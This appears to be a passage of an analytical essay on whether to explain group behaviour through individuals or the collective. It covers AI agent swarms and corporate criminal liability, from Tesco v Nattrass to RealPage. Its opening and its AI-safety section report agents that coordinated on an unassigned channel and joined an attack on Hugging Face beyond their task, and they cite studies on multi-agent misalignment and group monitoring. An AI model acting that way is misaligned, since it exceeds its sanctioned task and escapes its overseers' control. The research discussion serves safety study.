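Controlled experiments give the explanation some support. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), agents that could not finish a task asked their peers for help on a channel nobody had assigned to them. Training may also have contributed. In another reproduction, *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), agents contacted others much more often when their instructions said they had been trained to collaborate. The paper treats this as possible "crude evidence" about the effects of such training. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the agents' convergence on a board cannot by itself show which explanation is right.

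Incentives alone do not explain why some agents gave up their own chances. Some had little to lose, because they were near the end of their budgets or believed they had already spoiled their results. But one agent with a very large budget left also agreed to end its run after others urged it to. Predicting this requires knowing that the model was inclined to help its peers and what those peers had written to it. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, compares the agents to people in a disaster, who gather on whatever communication channel still works and improvise roles and norms. Strangers in a disaster may also take risks for one another without becoming a single agent.

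Grinbaum is right that an agent's original task is not enough to explain what it did, since its assignments, promises and idea of the common interest came from the board. But under the fourth question, an account of the members can include all of these. The benefit of the group-level description is mainly practical. An investigator who cannot read 70,000 messages can still expect a newcomer to take up an existing project, just as someone who knows a firm's past decisions can often guess its next one. To show that the Board pursued a goal of its own, a researcher would have to find it continuing with something that its members, given everything they had read, would not have chosen to do.

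## Whether to analyse the individuals or the collective

An investigator explaining the attack on Hugging Face could start with the agents and what each had read, or with the message board and its customs. Social scientists have argued over the same choice for more than a century. Methodological individualists hold that a complete explanation of what a group does must show how it results from what individuals believe and do. Methodological holists think that facts about the group can sometimes explain an outcome without tracing it to individuals.

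### The case for starting with individuals

The sociologist Max Weber set out the individualist position in 1922. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* explains, he didn't object to everyday talk of companies making plans or suffering losses. But he thought sociologists should treat such groups purely as the result of what individual people do, because only individuals act for reasons that an observer can understand. A statistician might find that wheat prices change with the date of the first frost. The economist Friedrich Hayek, who took up Weber's view, argued that we don't really understand this pattern until we know that an early frost reduces the harvest, so sellers compete less and buyers compete more.

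The philosopher J. W. N. Watkins called an explanation "half-way" if it links one group-level fact to another, such as inflation to unemployment, and "rock-bottom" if it explains such facts in terms of individuals. The social theorist Jon Elster held that individuals' properties, goals, beliefs and actions can in principle explain every social phenomenon. According to Ylikoski's *Methodological Individualism* (2017), Elster regarded any mention of firms or nations as either harmless shorthand or a second-best explanation used when data or detailed theories are lacking.

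Much of the dispute is about what an individual-level account may include. Ylikoski describes a dilemma that Geoffrey Hodgson poses for individualists. It is hard to see how anyone could produce an account that mentions only individuals. But if the account also includes the relations between them, it includes most of what holists want, since institutions consist largely of relations and rules. The same problem affects the fourth question for judging a case, which compares the group-level description with a good account of the members. An account of OpenAI's agents can include everything they read on the board, but it then contains much of what made them a group.

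Ylikoski suggests that individualists really care about agency. Game theory is their favourite example of individualism in practice, yet game theorists often treat a firm or a state as a single player. They also focus more on how rule changes affect the outcome than on the players' mental lives. Individualists accept treating a firm as one player because they think they understand how the people inside it produce its decisions. They object when someone ascribes goals to a nation or a social class without any such account. By that standard, one can say that a company wants something, but not that a trading floor does.

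### From the group to its members and back

The sociologist James Coleman drew a diagram of what a full social explanation should contain. Its arrows run from a condition of the group at the top left, down to individuals, and back up to an outcome for the group at the top right. Many sociologists call it "Coleman's boat" because of its shape. Ylikoski (2021), in *Understanding the Coleman boat*, reads each arrow as a claim that changing one thing would change the next. The table applies the diagram to one of Coleman's examples, Weber's theory about Protestantism and capitalism, and to the toll on Pigou's short road.

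| Stage | Weber's theory | Toll on the short road |
|---|---|---|
| Group condition | Protestant doctrine spreads | The city introduces a toll |
| Individuals' values, beliefs or opportunities | Believers acquire certain values | Each driver finds the short road less attractive |
| Individual actions | Believers approach economic life differently | Half the drivers take the long road |
| Group outcome | A capitalist economy develops | The average journey falls from 60 minutes to 45 |

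The step from individual actions to the group outcome is easy to neglect. Coleman complained that Weber was "almost totally silent" about how the changed behaviour of many people combined to produce capitalism. Adding up what each person does is rarely enough to explain the outcome, as the delays on Pigou's roads show.

The diagram also helps check a claim that links two group-level facts. Ylikoski imagines university leaders who believe that changing professors' salaries will improve the university's research. They should be able to say how. Higher pay might attract better applicants, or it might only make the existing staff richer. If nobody can give a plausible account supported by some evidence, we have good reason to doubt that the pay rise would work.

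The lower half of Coleman's diagram can contain companies or other organisations instead of people, so a holist can use it too. Understanding Society's *Causal pathways through Coleman’s boat* (2012) describes a simulation game he used to illustrate his idea, in which each role defines its player's interests or goals. A new player who takes over a role also adopts its goals, so an observer may be able to predict the game without knowing who is playing.

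### When it doesn't matter who the members are

The main argument for analysing the collective is that many different sets of individual acts can produce the same group outcome. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between a long road that always takes 60 minutes and a short road that takes 0.12 minutes for each driver using it. Drivers switch to whichever road is faster until both take 60 minutes, which happens when 500 of them are on the short road. More than 10²⁹⁹ different sets of 500 drivers could be on the short road, and all of them produce the same journey time. An observer can therefore predict the journey time exactly from the number of drivers alone, but not from the choices of 300 particular drivers.

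The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit use this idea to defend group-level explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* gives the example of crime rising after unemployment does. An individual-level explanation would list the people who lost their jobs, became frustrated and short of money, and turned to crime. Pointing to the rise in unemployment adds that an increase in crime was almost bound to happen. If those particular people had not turned to crime, others would have.

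Jackson and Pettit call this a programme explanation. A computer program ensures that a certain result appears, although the electronics physically produce it. Similarly, high unemployment makes it very likely that some people will commit more crimes, whoever they turn out to be.

Which explanation is more useful depends on who is asking. A detective needs the burglars' names, but a minister who wants fewer burglaries needs to know about unemployment. Erik Weber and Jeroen Van Bouwel criticise Jackson and Pettit for overlooking such practical considerations.

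### Whether the group causes anything

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim is known for the exclusion argument, an objection that first arose in debates about the mind and the brain. Applied to groups, it challenges the idea that, for example, the unemployment rate causes crime. The rate supervenes on facts about individuals, meaning that it depends entirely on them, and those individuals' circumstances, motives and actions are already enough to produce the crimes. A crime does not normally have two causes that would each have been enough, the way a death does when two fatal bullets hit the victim at once. The unemployment rate therefore seems to have nothing left to cause.

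Programme explanation can withstand Kim's argument because it does not require the group-level fact to be a cause. But this concedes a good deal to Kim, since it means we could learn something about the causes of crime from the unemployment rate even though the rate would not be one of those causes.

Christian List and Kai Spiekermann reply more directly. They say that one thing causes another if it systematically makes a difference to whether the other happens. This is close to interventionism, the view that a cause is something we could change to change its effect. Their example is the failed climate summit in Copenhagen, which had a great many parties and no common interest. The summit would still have failed with somewhat different delegates, so the number of parties and the lack of a common interest made the difference, rather than the exact combination of individuals.

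This comparison is a little unfair to individualists, who do not have to cite the exact combination. "Most delegates put their own country first" is a statement about individuals, and it could still be true if the delegates were somewhat different. List and Spiekermann show that a good explanation leaves out irrelevant detail, but it is less clear that they show the group is a separate cause. Individualists can also accept that the group-level fact makes a difference but ask for the mechanism before calling it an explanation.

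Even if the holists are right, it does not follow that groups are agents. A group-level fact, such as an unemployment rate or the number of cars on a road, can be the best thing to measure or change even when the group has no beliefs or goals.

### A rule for choosing the level

A working rule based on the interventionist reply is to analyse a group at the level where an intervention has the same predictable effect regardless of how it is carried out or who the members are. A valid causal abstraction has to meet a similar requirement.

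Suppose the city in the example with 1,000 drivers wants to shorten journeys. It persuades one driver to give up the short road for good, which briefly cuts the journey there to 59.88 minutes. Another driver then switches to the short road, and it takes 60 minutes again. Persuading 100 drivers fails in the same way. But if the city introduces a toll on the short road that drivers dislike as much as a 30-minute delay, enough of them leave the road to cut the journey there to 30 minutes.

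| Intervention | Drivers on the short road | Journey on the short road | Average journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Persuade 100 drivers to leave it | 500 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Toll worth 30 minutes | 250 | 30 minutes | 52.5 minutes |

The toll works whichever 250 drivers remain, so the city should analyse the roads and their rules rather than particular drivers.

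In other groups, changing one member fixes a problem that changing the rules does not. Suppose five AI agents are writing a sales forecast. One looks up last year's sales, misreads 40 million as 400 million, and passes the figure to the other four, who each write a draft. Their manager notices that the forecast looks odd and adds a rule that the four writers must vote on every number. They all have the same wrong figure, so they all approve it. Correcting the agent that looked up the figure fixes all four drafts. Similarly, changing how one car drove was enough to damp the waves on the circular track.

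One weakness of the rule is that interventions on a group still work through its members. If employers started refunding the toll, drivers would ignore it and the short road would fill up again. Someone who had only seen that tolls shorten journeys would not expect this. Tracing the route in Coleman's diagram would have led them to ask why drivers respond to tolls.

*The Palgrave Handbook of Methodological Individualism, Volume 2* discusses methodological localism. Localists hold that social scientists can cite an organisation's structure as a cause of how well it performs, without describing what motivates its members. That is reasonable as long as those motives stay much the same. When they change, an analyst needs to look at the individuals again.

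### Whether groups of AI agents need their own safety tests

AI safety researchers also disagree about whether to analyse the individuals or the collective. They usually treat alignment, which roughly means behaving as people intend, as a property of a single AI system. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that this is not enough because alignment "does not compose", meaning that agents that are each aligned can form a group that is not.

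Großmann cites Shen and colleagues' work on teams, De Marzo and colleagues' work on lasting majorities, and two other experiments from 2026. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal and found that private communication could lead them to pursue conflicting goals and do worse as a group. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing the order in which agents interact could substantially alter a group's decisions, even with the same models and prompts. Under the working rule, this result is especially good evidence for testing groups, because the members were the same and the difference must have come from how they interacted.

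Großmann accepts that none of these studies established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so the studies don't prove that perfectly aligned agents would behave badly in a group. But a developer who relies on tests of single agents needs good behaviour to carry over to groups, and the experiments show that it sometimes doesn't.

In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) give the example of four AI agents that must work together to deliver medical aid after an earthquake. One represents a humanitarian organisation that wants aid to go where the need is greatest. Two represent governments that each want their own citizens to come first, and the last represents a logistics company that wants to keep costs down. Even if every agent served its client faithfully, the aid could still go to the wrong people. Testing each agent's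 loyalty to its client would not reveal this problem, so Carichon and colleagues call for simulations and benchmarks in which agents interact.

Groups might also become much more capable than their members. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider how AI might progress from human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning that it outperforms large organisations of people. One possible path is group agents such as fully automated companies, whose beliefs and goals might differ from those of the AI agents inside them. They describe how to steer such groups as an open question. They also cite Tomašev and colleagues to support the idea that a group that divides up tasks well could far exceed the sum of its members' abilities. This is a forecast, but if it is right, keeping every agent below some level of ability would not keep the group below it.

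The opposing worry is that talk of swarms and hive minds hides the people and design choices behind each agent. In the Hugging Face incident, people built the benchmark, ran many copies of one model on it and left the agents a way to exchange messages. They could have chosen differently at each step, but as Grinbaum warned, a headline about what the swarm "wanted" mentions none of these choices. Watkins had a similar motive when he tried to keep "superhuman agents" out of explanations of history. Großmann thinks single-agent tests are inadequate, but he shares part of this concern and argues that the people who deploy AI agents or supply them with resources should remain identifiable and accountable.

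There are also scientific reasons to focus on the members. Results from one group may not apply well to another with a different size or different roles, and nobody can test every possible group. A good account of a single agent can be reused for many groups, as in Flint and colleagues' simulations. Improving the members can also fix a group's problem. In two of Shen and colleagues' three settings, a newer model nearly closed the gap between teams and single agents.

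Großmann quotes an agent that took part in the attack despite recognising that it was outside the intended task: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Both sides could cite this remark. The task was impossible because of how people had designed the benchmark, but a test of that agent alone would not have shown the influence of its peers.

The two positions can be combined, because testing a group does not require treating it as an agent. A tester can run the agents together, change their order, roles, communication channels or underlying model, and record which changes affect the result. Someone chose each of these settings, so the same test can help show whose decisions mattered.

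Großmann doubts that passing such a test would be enough, because a well-behaved group can still cause harm when it interacts with people and institutions. For example, a public office might easily handle a reasonable comment on a planning proposal from one AI agent, but not from ten thousand. He therefore prefers continuous monitoring to one-time certification. It is also unclear who would test a group whose members belong to different owners. In the earthquake example, each client could test its own agent, but none controls the other three.

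## How the law divides liability between a company and its people

When a company breaks the law, a court may hold the company liable, or the people who acted for it, or both. In most countries a company is a legal person, so it can own property and be prosecuted in its own name. Fourie distinguishes legal personhood, which allows someone to hold rights and duties, from legal agency, the ability to change them by acting. A newborn baby is a legal person but lacks legal agency, so it cannot make binding contracts.

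A company acts only through people, so a court needs an attribution rule, which determines whose acts and whose state of mind count as the company's. This seldom causes trouble in civil claims. If a delivery driver carelessly injures a cyclist while working, the cyclist can usually sue the driver's employer. Green, in *The story of corporate manslaughter* (2026), says that criminal law also works well for companies when prosecutors don't have to prove intent, as with many health and safety offences. Crimes such as fraud are harder because they require a guilty state of mind. Green quotes Lord Haldane, a senior British judge, who said in 1915 that a corporation has "no mind of its own".

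### Any employee, or only those at the top

US federal courts use vicarious liability, which treats an employee's crime as the company's if the employee was doing their job and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. The leading case is *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). Managers at the railway had committed a crime by secretly giving sugar shippers a discount on the published freight rates. The Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction, reasoning that corporations carried out most of the country's business, so the government could not control abuses effectively if corporations were immune.

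A company can be guilty under this rule even if the employee disobeyed the company's instructions. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a hotel's purchasing agent threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a local association. His managers had told him not to take part in such a boycott, but an appeal court still upheld Hilton's conviction.

According to *Corporate Prosecutions*, guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service and the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), English courts use vicarious liability mainly for offences that require no guilty mind. For other crimes they developed the identification doctrine, under which only the "directing mind and will" of a company counts as the company. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1972), a branch had run out of washing powder at an advertised low price and charged a customer the full price. Tesco had a defence if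 it had taken reasonable precautions and the mistake was "another person's". The House of Lords, then the highest UK court, accepted that the branch manager was another person because he was too junior to count as the company.

Even a chief executive may be too junior to count as a company's directing mind. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, a directing mind must have full discretion to act independently of the board in the relevant matter. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) charged Barclays over how it raised money from Qatar in 2008, but in 2018 the High Court refused to revive the charges because the executives involved had needed the board's approval. The SFO also prosecuted four former executives, but secured no convictions.

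The identification doctrine therefore works best against companies that have the weakest claim to be group agents. If a founder makes every decision, prosecutors can easily find the directing mind, although the company may have no views apart from the founder's. When decisions come from the kind of structure French describes, no single person may qualify as the directing mind. In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), the UK government argued for reform partly on the ground that the old test put small firms at a disadvantage.

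### Looser versions of the English rule

*Meridian Global Funds Management Asia v Securities Commission* (1995) offered a more flexible approach. Two investment managers had used Meridian's money to buy a large stake in a New Zealand company without telling the board. The law required an investor to disclose such a stake as soon as it knew it had one. The Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from New Zealand, held that Meridian knew because the manager who made the purchase knew. Counting only the board's knowledge would have given companies a reason to keep their boards ignorant.

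Lord Hoffmann, who gave the judgment, said that courts should work out whose knowledge a particular law was meant to cover. Those people can differ from law to law, so there is no point in looking for a single place where a company's mind is located. This rule is more sensible, but its results are harder to predict, and the court in the Barclays case still relied on the *Tesco* principle.

Parliament then widened the rule. For a list of economic crimes committed on or after 26 December 2023, a company was guilty if a senior manager committed the crime while acting within their actual or apparent authority. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, replaced this test with one that covers every kind of crime. A senior manager is anyone, whatever their job title, who plays a significant role in managing, or making decisions about, the whole or a substantial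 part of the organisation's activities. National Law Review's *Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives the example of a finance director who commits fraud when preparing the accounts, and adds that prosecutors can still use the identification doctrine.

The new test covers people further down the hierarchy, but Mondaq's *Corporate Criminal Liability Just Got Broader* points out that prosecutors must still prove the underlying offence against an individual senior manager. If ten managers each make a small, innocent mistake, the test does not apply, however serious the combined result.

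A senior manager who defrauds the company may make the company guilty of that fraud, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). It is hard to see this as the company pursuing a goal of its own. The law firm reported in July 2026 that prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 test, so nobody knows how courts will interpret "a substantial part" of a company's activities.

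### Culture and procedures

Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, a company has the required intention, knowledge or recklessness if it expressly or implicitly authorised or permitted the crime. Prosecutors can show this through what the board or a senior manager did. They can also look beyond particular people and show that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated the crime, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. Culture here includes the attitudes, policies, rules and practices in the company or in the relevant part of it.

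The culture provisions come closer than the other rules to treating the company as an agent in its own right, since a culture can persist after everyone who created it has left. They also make prosecution harder. A written policy is easy to produce in court, but proving that staff routinely ignored it may take evidence from many of them. Prosecutors have rarely relied on these provisions.

Under the UK's failure-to-prevent offences, a company can be guilty whatever it knew or intended. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone who performs services for it pays a bribe to win it business, but it has a defence if it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Parliament created similar offences in 2017 for helping people to evade tax, and a similar offence for fraud took effect in September 2025. The fraud offence applies only to organisations that meet at least two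 of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet above £18 million and more than 250 employees.

A simple case shows how the rules differ. Suppose a junior trader at a large trading firm lies to a client to win business for the firm, and nobody else there knows. The table gives the likely result if prosecutors can prove the lie was fraud.

| Rule | The firm had good training and checks | The firm ignored warnings about such lies |
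|---|---|---|
| US vicarious liability | Guilty of fraud | Guilty of fraud |
| UK identification doctrine | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| UK senior-manager test | Not guilty | Not guilty, unless a senior manager committed an offence |
| Australian corporate culture | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty of fraud |
| UK failure to prevent fraud | Not guilty | Guilty of failing to prevent it |

Vicarious liability treats the careful firm and the careless one the same, although US prosecutors may decide not to charge the careful firm. The identification doctrine doesn't distinguish them either. Only the last two rules depend on how the firm is organised, which is the part of its behaviour that belongs most clearly to the firm rather than the trader.

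### Adding up what employees know

Sometimes no single employee knows enough to be guilty of a crime, but the employees' combined knowledge would be enough. US prosecutors faced this problem in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer cashed several cheques at once with the same teller, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in total. The bank did not report any of these transactions.

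The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs.

| | Knew about the withdrawal? | Knew that such withdrawals must be reported? |
|---|---|---|
| Teller | Yes | No |
| Employee responsible for reporting rules | No | Yes |
| Bank, according to the judge's instruction | Yes | Yes |

Neither employee knew that the bank was breaking the law, but the bank counted as knowing it. The appeal court approved the instruction. It observed that corporations divide knowledge among their staff, and it did not want them to escape liability by doing so.

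The crime also required the bank to have acted wilfully. The court held that the jury could infer this from the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties, not from adding up innocent facts. There was evidence that tellers found the withdrawals strange and suspected the customer of trying to avoid a report. The case therefore gives less support to the idea of a purely collective guilty mind than the judge's instruction suggests.

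Later courts have mostly refused to go further. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the government accused a contractor of falsely certifying that it had no conflicts of interest. The trial judge had allowed the jury to combine different employees' knowledge. A federal appeals court rejected this because the company could then have been liable for knowingly making a false claim even if no employee knew the claim was false.

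The problem is clearest in fraud. Suppose a salesperson at the trading firm honestly tells a client that a bond is safe, while an analyst on another floor has just learned that its issuer is about to fail. Together they know that the statement is false, but neither has tried to deceive anyone. Deception requires someone to make a statement while believing it to be false, and combining what the two employees know doesn't mean that either of them did so.

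The same example shows how collective knowledge differs from the risk committee's judgments. The committee combines its members' opinions through a procedure, records the result and acts on it. Nobody at the trading firm has put together what the salesperson and the analyst know, so the firm cannot use their combined knowledge to decide what to say. List and Pettit require an agent to act on its representations, and by that standard the firm does not yet believe that the bond is unsafe. The simulated flock was in much the same position, because its birds jointly carried information about a predator but only an outside observer combined it.

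The appeal court in the bank's case still had a good point about incentives, because a firm that could never be liable for knowledge scattered among its staff would have a reason to keep them from talking to each other. Offences based on negligence or poor procedures deal with this better. Prosecutors could try to show that a careful firm would have made sure the salesperson heard from the analyst. They would not need to pretend that the firm knew about the bond.

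### The Zeebrugge ferry disaster

On 6 March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes, killing nearly 200 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin, and the officer who was supposed to check them had left for the bridge. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge and had no warning light, so he assumed they were closed because nobody had reported a problem. Captains had asked the company for lights, but managers on shore had dismissed the idea.

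List cites the disaster as an example of a responsibility gap, a harm for which no individual can be blamed or held liable to a degree that matches the harm. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. But each person involved could point to someone else's failure, and no one person's mistake seemed to account for so many deaths.

Prosecutors charged seven people and the ferry's operator, by then called P&O European Ferries (Dover), with manslaughter. The judge accepted that a company could commit manslaughter. But under the identification doctrine, prosecutors had to show that a directing mind of the company was personally guilty, and they could not combine several people's lesser failings to make the company guilty. In October 1990 the judge told the jury to acquit the company and five of the individuals, and prosecutors dropped the case against the other two.

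List says the gap arose because the ferry company was not treated as a responsible agent. This is true of the outcome, but the company did stand trial. The court lacked an attribution rule that fitted the way the company had failed. Calling a company an agent does not make it liable unless the law also defines what counts as its guilt.

Parliament eventually created such a rule in the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. Prosecutors must show that an organisation owed the victim a duty of care and that its gross breach of that duty caused or contributed to the death. The way senior managers ran or organised its activities must have been a substantial element of the breach. Mondaq's *Corporate Manslaughter* explains that prosecutors can now add together the failings of several managers, supervisors and employees. A case against the ferry company would probably be stronger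 under this Act, since prosecutors could combine the dismissed request for lights with the poor checks on board.

The 2007 Act is easier to defend than the instruction in the Bank of New England case because it adds up failings rather than knowledge. If three departments each do only a third of their required safety checks, the company has done too little, even if no department knew what the others were leaving out. No one has to claim that the company knew the ship was unsafe.

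### Pettit's case for blaming the company

Pettit argues that holding the company itself responsible can close the gap. List, who builds on Pettit's argument, gives three conditions for being fit to be held responsible:

- Moral agency: the agent can judge what is right and wrong and respond to those judgments.
- Knowledge: it has the information that it needs to judge its choices, or reasonable access to it.
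- Control: it has the control required to choose between its options.

A well-organised company can meet these conditions. It may have an ethics committee that considers objections, staff who report risks and managers who can stop a project. Pettit calls such a company "conversable", meaning people can challenge it with reasons and expect reasons in reply. The company's members may have excuses that the company lacks. For example, a member of the risk committee may have voted honestly on one premise without supporting the decision that followed.

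List accepts that people remain responsible for their own roles, such as carrying out a company's decisions, authorising them or designing the organisation. In the ferry case, these people could include the crew, the directors and whoever set the safety procedures. But he claims that their combined responsibility may still be less than we would assign to one person who had caused the same harm deliberately or carelessly.

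An individualist can reply that sometimes we should just accept a gap in responsibility. If everyone behaved reasonably, the harm may have been an accident, and wanting to blame someone does not show that anyone is to blame. List agrees that a gap alone proves nothing, since a hurricane can do great damage without being responsible for it. But he thinks companies are different because the harms they cause come from an agent's actions. The argument therefore depends on the company meeting the three conditions as well as on the size of the gap.

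This creates a problem for cases like Zeebrugge. A sloppy company may have no working procedure for noticing danger or considering objections, so it may be less fit to be held responsible than a careful one. It would be perverse if a company could avoid blame by being badly organised. To prevent this, List proposes that regulators allow powerful organisations to operate in high-stakes settings only if they have structures that make them fit to be held responsible. He suggests that regulators could also require them to hold enough assets or insurance to pay for harm.

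### Who pays when a company is punished

A court cannot imprison a company, so it usually imposes a fine. The fine takes money that would otherwise have gone to shareholders, staff or customers, most of whom did nothing wrong. In 1909 the Supreme Court rejected the New York Central railway's argument that its conviction in effect punished innocent stockholders.

Shareholders do benefit when a crime raises profits, and limited liability caps their losses at what they invested. But the shareholders who gain may not be the ones who pay. Suppose a company earns an extra £1 million through fraud, and its shareholders sell their shares at a high price before anyone finds out. If a court later fines the company £1 million, the new shareholders bear the loss while the old ones keep their gains.

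The guidance for English prosecutors reflects some of these worries. One factor against prosecution is that a conviction would harm the company out of proportion to the offence. Another is that the company has become "effectively a different body", for instance because all the culpable people have left or because it has changed its structures so that the crime could not happen again. But if a company remains the same agent when its staff change, replacing the culpable people should not remove its guilt, although changing how it makes decisions might make it less likely to offend again.

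Critics also worry that a fine lets the guilty individuals escape. A manager who broke the law to win a bonus may have moved to another job by the time the company pays. If companies treat fines as a cost of doing business, the threat may not change what managers do. If a company's actions always originate with its members, as Velasquez holds, then we should punish those members instead. But after Zeebrugge, punishing only the crew members closest to the doors would have left the company's safety system unchanged.

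### Making individuals answer for the company

US law goes unusually far in holding managers responsible for offences they did not personally commit. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a company bought drugs, repackaged them under its own label and shipped some that were mislabelled or below standard. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted its president, Dotterweich. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, although nobody had shown that he knew about the shipments. It held that the food and drug law could place the burden on a person in a responsible position rather than on the public, who could not protect themselves.

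*United States v. Park* (1975) clarified the rule. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in one of its warehouses and told him, but a later inspection found that the problem remained. Acme pleaded guilty. Park said he had delegated the cleaning to staff he trusted. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. An officer who was powerless to prevent a violation has a defence.

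Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine. The doctrine makes it harder for managers to avoid blame by pointing to the division of labour, but it can also punish someone who was only one cause among many. It mostly applies to public-welfare laws, such as those on food and drugs, and Park's fine was only $250. Extending it to crimes with long prison sentences would be much harder to justify, since a person could go to prison for years without having known what was happening.

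UK statutes more often require some personal fault. Many make a director or manager guilty if the company committed an offence with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect. In a 2008 case cited by the Crown Prosecution Service, the House of Lords said that an officer consents only if they knew the important facts and agreed to what the company did. A court can infer this from the circumstances, without a written agreement.

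Prosecutors have also tried to stop companies from settling cases without naming anyone. In 2015, the US Justice Department announced that a company would get credit for cooperating only if it handed over all relevant facts about the individuals involved. The department narrowed the requirement in 2018 to people who were substantially involved, then restored the broader version in 2021.

A similar pressure exists in England, where a company, but not an individual, can sometimes make a deferred prosecution agreement. The court suspends the case while the company keeps to the agreed terms. The National Law Review reports that, under Serious Fraud Office guidance from October 2026, a company that promptly reports itself and fully cooperates can normally expect an invitation to negotiate an agreement. Withholding material that prosecutors need for a case against its people counts strongly in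 favour of prosecuting the company. A company may therefore gain by giving evidence against the people whose acts made it liable, and its interests can openly conflict with theirs.

### Convicting both

A company and its people can both be convicted. In the New York Central case, the jury convicted an assistant traffic manager as well as the railway. English prosecutors normally prefer to have everyone connected with an offence tried together, and under their guidance, prosecuting a company should not be a substitute for prosecuting guilty individuals. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Bill* describes a company's fine as additional to any sentences for its people.

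Recent cases follow this pattern. Mondaq reports that a court fined FDS Waste Services £640,000 after a reversing vehicle struck and killed a worker, and that its director received a suspended prison sentence for a related health and safety offence. After a building collapsed and killed a labourer, Stonehurst Estates was fined £450,000, its director received a suspended sentence, and its site foreman received a community order. According to Green and the prosecutors' announcement, around the start of December 2026 prosecutors charged two companies with corporate manslaughter over the collapse of Didcot power station and charged five people in connection with it.

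The company and its people can be guilty of different things. A director may have ignored a warning, while the company had no system for passing warnings on. Fining the company gives it a reason to build such a system, and punishing the director gives other directors a reason to use it.

A company and its people can also face different outcomes. The jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree on a verdict for his company. Even when an employee is guilty, a company may avoid conviction for a failure-to-prevent offence by proving that its procedures were good. English prosecutors usually cannot try a dissolved company unless a court restores it, but they can prosecute its former officers for consent, connivance or neglect if they prove that the company committed the offence.

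## Liability for groups that are not legal persons

Nobody can sue a market, a stream of traffic or a set of AI agents from several firms, because none of these is a legal person. Courts and regulators have to find people or companies to hold liable for what the group did, or change the conditions under which its members interact. They did both after the flash crash. Exchanges cancelled the trades furthest from normal prices and introduced new limits on sudden price moves. US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the futures market by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but people still dispute how much his orders contributed to the crash.

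### When similar prices amount to an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. The owners break the law if they agree by phone to raise their prices, but not if one station raises its price and the other's owner sees the sign and follows, even though drivers pay just as much. Lawyers call the second case parallel conduct, and it is legal even if each owner expected the other to follow.

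In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused the large regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because it described only parallel conduct, meaning that the companies had acted alike, and each company had its own reasons not to expand. Claimants must now allege facts that make an agreement plausible before they can demand a company's internal documents. This is difficult because those documents usually contain the best evidence of a secret agreement.

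Claimants can use circumstantial evidence to prove an agreement. The Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026) lists three "plus factors" that suggest one: a motive to fix prices, conduct against a firm's own interests, and signs of a traditional conspiracy. It describes an agreement as a "meeting of minds" or a commitment to a common scheme. A group with such an agreement is more like the people who formed a chain to rescue a child than a company with a decision procedure. Section 1 can therefore apply to a group that is not an agent. If a court finds a conspiracy, each member can be liable for three times the whole overcharge.

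Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs would probably not lead to liability, because firms that each chose such a program independently would have made no agreement, even if the programs then learned to keep prices high together.

### Competitors that use the same pricing software

The line is harder to draw when competitors all take advice from the same algorithm. Lawyers compare the arrangement to a wheel, with the software company as the hub and its customers as the spokes. Automatic liability for price-fixing also requires a rim, which is an agreement among the customers.

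In 2024, the Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, the largest US provider of software for setting apartment rents. They later added six property managers as defendants. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the complaint alleged that landlords had agreed to share private data, such as rental applications and new leases, and that by adopting software designed to align rents, they had agreed to align them. Some of the software's rules overrode its ordinary calculations and tended to push rents up.

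RealPage settled in November 2025. With narrow exceptions, it may no longer use competing landlords' private data to recommend rents. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. It must let landlords reject its recommendations, and a monitor will check its compliance for three years. The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025) reports that the company paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reports that the court approved the settlement in May 2026. The settlement did not decide whether the software had broken the law.

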